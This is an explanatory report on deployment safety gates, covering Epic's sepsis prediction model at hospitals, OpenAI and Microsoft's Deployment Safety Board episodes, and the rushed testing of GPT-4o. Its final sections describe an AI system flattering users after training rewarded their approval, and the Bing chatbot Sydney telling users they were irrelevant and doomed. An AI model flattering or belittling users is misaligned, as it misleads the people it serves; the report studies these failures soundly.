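Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. It released its sepsis model in 2017 or 2018 (accounts differ). Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

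A hospital that already had Epic's software needed no new supplier, and Epic did not charge for the model. Procurement staff therefore had little to review, and IT reviewers may have seen the model as a new feature of a system they had already approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review the model first either, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the FDA cleared a rival system from Bayesian Health in 2026.

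The remaining gate was local validation, and each hospital had to decide for itself whether to do it. Health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Hospitals also had reasons to switch the model on. Federal agencies judge them on sepsis, and the health news outlet STAT found in 2021 that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that this "honor roll" program was voluntary. The program required a sepsis prediction model, but hospitals could use another vendor's or build their own. Epic announced a new honor roll in August 2026, according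 to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*.

There is little documentation of who pushed for the model inside hospitals. Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, names two senior physicians as clinical leads of its sepsis project in a case study written for an award (Ochsner, 2024). This shows that doctors backed the model, but not that they bypassed a check.

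A gate can therefore probably fail without a determined champion if the software is already installed, costs nothing and comes with a reward. Staff who turned on the alerts without local validation overrode a gate only if their hospital required that validation.

### What the Michigan study found

In 2021 a team led by Karandeep Singh at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of the sepsis model. Michigan's hospital was already using the model. Singh also headed the health system's Clinical Intelligence Committee, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

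The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent, although it flagged 18 percent of all stays.

Researchers often summarize such a model with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would produce 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

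Most of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis, as Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A model can score well on Epic's definition by detecting what doctors already suspect, much as a model for collapsed lungs may learn to recognize the chest tubes used to treat them.

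A later study of 77,000 adults supported this explanation. The first version relied on data clinicians recorded after they had begun to suspect sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). When the researchers used only predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture, accuracy fell to about 53 percent according to HealthITAnalytics, barely better than guessing.

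### Why only one alert in eight was right

Working out what an alert meant to a nurse requires two more measures. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, was 33 percent at Michigan. Specificity, the share of hospital stays without sepsis that do not trigger one, was 83 percent.

In 1,000 hospital stays, 70 would involve sepsis and 930 would not. The model would flag 33 percent of the 70, or about 23. It would also wrongly flag 17 percent of the 930, or about 158. Of 181 flagged stays, then, 23 would really involve sepsis:

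(0.33 × 0.07) ÷ (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) ≈ 0.13

This result, about one in eight, is the positive predictive value. It depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model, so a vendor cannot give one figure that holds for every customer. At a hospital where only 2 percent of stays involved sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about once in 26 alerts.

Doctors also learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, and staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one. Some hospitals might accept that workload, since early treatment can save a life. But a person quoted by MedCity News (2021) described "moral distress" among nurses, who wondered at each alert whether they were failing the patient. According to STAT, there were so many alerts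 that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

Epic disputed the study, saying Michigan had set a low threshold, which would likely produce more false alarms. However, Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, later used the same threshold of 6 and described it as Epic's recommendation. Epic also told Tech Brew (2021) that the study's scenario lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". This is a fair point about how hospitals should use the model, but it makes a hospital that skipped those steps look worse.

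Epic also said that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22 percent at Prisma Health, and it told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that studies had linked the model to antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. These results are compatible with Michigan's, because a mediocre alert can still help if a hospital adjusts it and gives staff time to respond. STAT's 2021 investigation found hospitals that reported benefits after at least a year of refinement.

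Harris Health turned on the first version in December 2022, about 18 months after the Michigan study, having collected data beforehand for quality assurance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency department encounters from 2023, when the alerts were live. The model caught 14.7 percent of cases within a six-hour window, and 7.6 percent of its alerts were right. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. The patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had lower incomes, and the researchers thought this population probably differed from the one Epic had used to build the model.

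### A better model that still varies between hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic recommended training it on each hospital's own data before clinical use. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organizations were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

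Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had first tuned it on their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers used the threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases at each one.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
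| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case occurring within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. In the same study, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at most 14 percent of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis.

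Even so, none of these hospitals could safely have copied another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The hospitals could not have seen this from the AUC alone. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was much rarer there than at Oregon, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis.

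Local checks can also reveal problems in how a hospital works. The new model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up about 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory may need another way to catch them.

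The four systems had live alerts during the study, which may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That could have made the model look more accurate. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but a hospital may no longer be able to do that once it starts using a system, and these hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

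Two other Massachusetts health systems ran the second version before clinicians could see its scores. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues trained it on about 250,000 local encounters and tested it on 198,494 later ones (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. At a threshold that caught 82 percent of cases under one definition, staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged encounters to find one true case.

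*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model at Tufts Medicine without local training. Counting only each patient's highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When the predictions were judged hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician experiences, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours. At Tufts this lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert could silence a later true one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, but since it can also lower accuracy, a hospital should test its muting rule along with the model.

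One test before launch is also not enough. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals using Epic's model, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Clinicians and data scientists at Duke Health in North Carolina developed the model behind Sepsis Watch from Duke patients' records, so checking it on local patients was part of building it. They also planned who would respond. Alerts went to a designated team of rapid response nurses, who could then work with doctors to confirm the diagnosis and start treatment, according to HIMSS, a health technology association. This spared other staff most of the interruptions.

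HIMSS reports that the program reduced Duke's sepsis death rate by 31 percent. HIMSS has a stake in that result, because it credits its own scheme for rating hospitals' technology with guiding the work. Duke also changed the nurses' work at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to the model alone. The same caution applies to the 22 percent that Epic cites for Prisma Health. The evidence for the model itself is somewhat firmer, because Wong and colleagues note that published results for Sepsis Watch are generally better than their own results for Epic's second version.

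Duke's clinical champions were as eager as any to see their system used, and they put their effort into testing it and finding staff to answer the alerts. This work also gave colleagues better reasons to trust the system.

### How many hospitals test, and can small ones afford to?

In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals, 65 percent used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals were more likely to test models that predict inpatients' risks, which include sepsis models.

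Figures for 2024 look better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records software. Among users, 82 percent evaluated accuracy, 74 percent checked for bias and 79 percent evaluated or monitored the tools after launch, as Healthcare Dive reported. The rise from 61 to 82 percent may not be real progress, because the two analyses may have counted evaluations differently. A hospital could also report an evaluation after anything from a long silent trial to a brief look at some charts.

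Small hospitals have a reasonable objection to a strict testing rule. They have few data analysts, and some executives in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* said that validation is difficult when AI is embedded in a vendor's platform. If every hospital had to run a full study, many might have to go without the tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports that only 37 percent of independent hospitals used predictive models in 2024, compared with 86 percent of those in larger systems. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that this difference can become a gap in care for rural and independent hospitals serving vulnerable patients.

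Besides the cost, a small hospital may see too few sepsis cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Mass General Brigham's test included two small rural hospitals, which together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. With about 50 cases per hospital, an estimate that the model catches 60 percent of sepsis cases could be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. These two hospitals could rely on their parent system's analysts and its much larger test. Independent hospitals without that support could pool their results with similar neighbors.

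Even on its own, a small hospital can run the model silently for a month, count the alerts and read the flagged patients' charts. This would show how many alerts the nurses would face and roughly how many would be right, but it would not reliably show how many cases the model misses.

A hospital that cannot do even this might still be better off with Epic's second version than with nothing. Wong and colleagues report that it outperforms the simpler scoring checklists that many hospitals use. But their results come from four health systems that had all tuned the model first, so they do not show how well it works at a hospital that switches it on without tuning.

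## OpenAI, Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI and Microsoft had a shared rule for deploying their most capable AI models, whereas each hospital decided for itself whether to test Epic's sepsis model before using it. OpenAI (2023) told the UK government that the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The rule first applied to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

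Reports often conflate three episodes involving the Deployment Safety Board. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India before the board had approved it. Late that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told the company's directors that the board had approved three new GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one. In 2023 he reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, did not need the board's review.

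The safety board is also easy to confuse with OpenAI's board of directors. The directors oversaw the whole company and could dismiss Altman, while the safety board only reviewed models before release.

### The evidence from 2026

Much of the detail became public in the spring of 2026. In April, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken with more than a hundred people close to Altman and many times with Altman himself. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that Altman had acknowledged problems with telling people conflicting things, linked them to a wish to please, and talked about having changed. These reported comments address the general charge against Altman but neither confirm nor deny what he said about any particular safety review.

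Later that month, a trial began in Oakland, California, at which several of the people involved testified. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024 for betraying the company's nonprofit mission (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and the removal of Altman and Brockman (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

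Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he was suing mainly to undermine a rival. His lawyers had a strong incentive to ask questions that made Altman look dishonest. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell conceded on cross-examination that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

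Musk's legal claims concerned OpenAI's change into a for-profit company and its charitable goals, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* explains. A court could decide those claims for either side without deciding whether Altman misdescribed a safety review, so a verdict would not establish that the sworn testimony about the safety board is true.

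### GPT-4 in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

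Kokotajlo was partly repeating what others had told him, and Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later reversed this denial, according to an August 2024 letter to Altman from members of Congress Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan (2024). The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reports that Microsoft admitted the test only after the New Yorker investigation, but the letter shows that Microsoft had admitted it well over a year earlier.

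Shaw also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft, however, told the UK government that the joint board, set up in 2021, had reviewed GPT-4. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though the board may have changed its name or form in the meantime. Whichever account is right, the approval came after the India test had started.

There is no sign that Microsoft argued to the safety board beforehand that its test of Bing in India was not a deployment. That argument would have been a weak form of reclassification, because the people using Bing there were members of the public. Microsoft itself described the rule as requiring a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment".

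Accounts conflict about who was responsible. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a strong critic of Altman, wrote in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run it. A year later, his *OpenAI #16* attributed the test to someone at Microsoft. The accounts are consistent if OpenAI objected but did not insist. No public account names the Microsoft manager who championed the test.

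It is also unclear when Altman found out. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders at the time. But employees heard about the breach before the directors did. An employee took one director, Tasha McCauley, aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to the New Yorker investigation, as quoted by Mowshowitz. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

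The test appears to have done little harm. On November 23, 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that its chatbot had said "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). That chatbot may not have been using GPT-4. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using what it called "earlier models".

Campbell testified that the model in India posed little risk but that the precedent mattered. OpenAI's later tests support her view of the risk. Outside experts found that GPT-4 was poor at building working cyberattacks, and early versions failed to copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. But these results are weaker evidence that the decision to release the model was justified, since whoever started the test in India may not have had them. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests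 after seeing its testers' findings, so an early version may have lacked that training.

Mowshowitz argues that the test did more damage, because conversations with the Indian chatbot, known as Sydney, entered later AI systems' training data and may have permanently affected their behavior. This is speculative. Sydney became famous through its public release in February 2023, when it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Those conversations received far more coverage than anything from India, so they are a more likely source of any such effect.

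By Microsoft's account, the February release had gone through a safety review and many rounds of adversarial testing by Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft still had to limit the number of replies in each conversation to keep the chatbot from drifting. So the safety board might well have approved the India test and missed the same problem. But if Kokotajlo is right about the reports of strange behavior, the board had useful evidence from India and did not act on it.

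Microsoft set a bad precedent by ignoring the rule for GPT-4, the first model the rule covered. By Hilton's and Kokotajlo's accounts, nothing happened as a result. Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. In reply to him and other critics, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems". OpenAI had earlier said it would use "valuable lessons" from the board's review of GPT-4 in its later Preparedness Framework.

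### The three GPT-4 features

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman's Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* says the discrepancy came out when a director asked for the documents.

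Gizmodo, summarizing The New Yorker, says the false assurance was about GPT-4 itself. Hagey's version is more specific and fits better with the companies' statements that GPT-4 did pass review. Telling the directors that an unreviewed model had passed would be much more serious than being wrong about two of its features.

This may not have been an override. Neither summary reports that OpenAI released the two unapproved features, or names the people inside the company who wanted them. The rule required the safety board's approval before deployment, and OpenAI could still have obtained it before releasing them. The directors' oversight of the gate reportedly failed. They did not review models themselves, so they relied on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided. If Toner had accepted his answer, the directors would have had no reason to ask about the features again.

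Altman may have made an honest mistake, either because he was briefing the directors from memory or because he expected approvals that had not yet come through. But the directors had good reason to worry about an error that made two contested features look safer than the record showed. Toner later said this was typical of Altman, who "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" when the directors raised concerns (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on her account.

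Toner could check Altman's statement because the safety board kept records of its approvals. MD Anderson's auditors often had no comparable records. However, a record of approval doesn't show that the review was thorough. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial, reports that Toner compared making AI models to alchemy in her testimony and said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. So even the feature the board did approve may have had a fairly rough review.

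### GPT-4 Turbo and the call to the general counsel

In a recorded deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "no", as Futurism's *Under Oath* also reports. Press accounts of her testimony refer only to "a new model", but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

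Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and Murati made sure the model went to the safety board, according to AI Directory. Unlike in India, the review was not bypassed, though Altman may have been trying to avoid it.

There was a reasonable case for skipping the review. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, calls the idea "not crazy". The safety board had already examined GPT-4, and a cheaper model with similar abilities might add little danger. Requiring a full review for every small update would slow releases and could leave reviewers less time for truly new models. But further training can change how a model behaves, and a lower price lets more people use it, including those who misuse it.

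The rule, as OpenAI publicly described it, did not settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the board's review. If GPT-4 was above the capability threshold, a similarly capable GPT-4 Turbo presumably was too, but the companies may have had an understanding about updates to models that had already passed. OpenAI's description did not include the threshold, and Warren and Trahan were still asking Altman for it in 2024.

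Someone therefore had to interpret the rule, and Kwon, the general counsel, was a sensible choice. If he had concluded that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, releasing it without a review would have been legitimate, though perhaps unwise. According to Murati, Altman cited a legal opinion that the lawyers had not given. That would have made an arguable reclassification look settled and given Murati little reason to question it.

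The evidence for this episode is stronger than for the GPT-4 features because it includes sworn testimony from the person Altman spoke to, as well as Kwon's reported response at the time, that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Gizmodo took this quotation from the New Yorker investigation, which drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. The memos do not fully corroborate Murati because, according to Mowshowitz, much of Sutskever's evidence was screenshots from her. Kwon's response is more independent, but Altman might have misheard a lawyer or taken a casual remark as a decision. Murati's "no" is stronger evidence that Altman's statement was false than that he knew it was false.

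Murati could make this check easily because, as a senior executive, she could ask the general counsel directly and send the model for review without asking Altman first. An engineer told by the chief executive that the lawyers had cleared a release would probably have believed it or hesitated to check. Murati also testified that Altman undermined her and made a difficult job harder, but she described her criticism as "completely management related" and did not present it as a general complaint about safety.

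### Why the directors dismissed Altman

On November 16, 2023, the directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year and had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages for the other directors. Toner testified that Sutskever and Murati had supplied the documentation behind the decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

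TechCrunch describes the India test as one of the "red flags" that led to the dismissal. The directors also complained about the GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo, but many of their complaints had nothing to do with a safety review. Toner said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. That launch did not break the safety board's rule, which covered only GPT-4 and later models, but it gave the directors another reason to think that Altman was not keeping them informed. They were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

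Hagey also reported that Altman had falsely told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. Mowshowitz considers this alone enough to justify firing Altman. After the vote, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and he said, "I can't change my personality", according to people on the call. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not recall saying this.

A few weeks after the dismissal, Toner said it had been about trust and not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). But Warren and Trahan's letter quotes a Reuters report that the directors were partly concerned about selling advances before understanding their consequences. The two explanations overlap, because the directors could not inspect every model and could oversee safety only if the chief executive told them accurately what the safety board had approved. A false report about an approval would have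 damaged that oversight even if the feature was harmless.

Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence against Altman, but described many smaller incidents that together persuaded people not to rely on him. Some directors went further and concluded that someone they could not trust should not control such powerful technology, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The directors did not fire Altman over the India test or any one of the safety board episodes.

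### What Altman's return showed about the directors' power

Altman had often said in public that the directors could fire him and that this was important. They had the legal power to do this and fired him, but within days they had lost the support of nearly everyone they needed to run the company without him.

The directors were reluctant to explain their decision. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain it or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever signed it too, although their evidence had helped persuade the directors to act. Murati testified that she supported Altman's return because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled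 Her on Safety Review*.

The directors gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive five days after removing him. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. New directors included the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, who became chairman.

Mowshowitz infers from Hagey's account that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati as their source. This was considerate, but it left employees to choose between a successful chief executive and an accusation without details. If the directors had described the missing approvals and Kwon's contradiction of Altman, some employees might have hesitated to sign. It is hard to know how many, because employees also had money at stake. Kokotajlo, who had been at the company for about two years, valued his shares at $1.7 million.

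Microsoft's position weakened the directors further. The company ran the safety board jointly with OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff were now threatening to move to Microsoft. The directors could remove Altman, but they could not stop Microsoft from hiring the people who built the models. If those people had left, the safety board's authority over OpenAI's releases would have meant much less, because the work might have continued at Microsoft, which had already bypassed the board in India.

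After Altman returned, a review of his conduct did little to settle the facts. Mowshowitz, summarizing The New Yorker, says that it looked narrowly for crimes and that OpenAI never released a report. Misreporting a safety approval to a director can be a serious failure without being a crime, so a review limited to crimes could clear Altman without establishing what he had said about GPT-4. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and some directors said that OpenAI might need another investigation.

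In their 2024 letter, Warren and Trahan asked Altman to list every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety procedures. They also asked who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule that veto.

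## GPT-4o: a shortened safety test and an update that testers doubted

In their 2024 letter, Warren and Trahan also asked whether OpenAI had changed its safety reviews after employees warned that it had rushed GPT-4o, which it released that May. Unlike the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in India, GPT-4o went through a review before its release. But the testers had only about a week, and OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off.

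In 2024, a fixed launch date left less time for the safety review, and in 2025, good user ratings outweighed testers' doubts. Neither launch was clearly an override, because neither clearly broke a rule.

### A launch party before the tests

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a "preparedness" team to test its models for catastrophic risks, meaning harm to many people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-4o was the first big chance to use the team's new testing protocol. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a July 2024 article republished by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet the May launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

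The Post reported that the tests took a single week. Fortune (2024) put it at nine days, also citing unnamed sources.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had tested the model extensively and withheld some multimedia features for further safety work. A representative of the preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat it. The team had rehearsed for a few weeks and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the finished model arrived.

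In April, the representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let the testers object to the new version without canceling the launch.

However, the plan depended on the testers finding the problem in time. A week may be enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result or to fix the model and test it again. The team warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that time to analyze them would be limited. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of those the Post quoted said it had failed a test. They complained that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

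Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. The following spring, Windows Central relayed a report that testers might get less than a week with the company's next reasoning model, o3. A person who knew about the testing said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology "was less important". The report came out before o3 did, so the tests may have lasted longer, but it suggests that OpenAI was still under pressure to test quickly.

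### How the update learned to flatter

By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was the model they got by default. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to seek people's approval instead of giving them better answers. OpenAI published two posts describing how its GPT-4o update became sycophantic: *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2.

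The problem began in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

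OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest answer wins:

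honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If the main signal counts for only 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training now pushes the model toward flattery even though neither answer has changed.

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user might give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan and lose money on the plan a year later, but the training would include only the thumbs-up.

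### What the tests measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which use prepared questions rather than live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on deliberate misuse, although OpenAI also tested the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination (a model making things up) and deception mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to launch.

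No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

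Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their behavior with that of other users. A version known internally as HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Staff called the remaining check a "vibe check". Experienced specialists talked to the model at length and judged whether it behaved as OpenAI intended. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to agree with users in extravagant language.

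The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem internally but did not name it in their formal feedback. If the people deciding on the launch knew about the Slack discussion, they had been warned of a specific fault.

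### Why the numbers won

In its second post, OpenAI said it had to choose between withholding the update because of the testers' subjective concerns and launching it because the evaluations and A/B tests were positive. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. In early 2023, OpenAI had started tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which Turley said was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Neither OpenAI's posts nor the Times investigation identifies who made the final decision, so it would be unfair to blame Turley alone.

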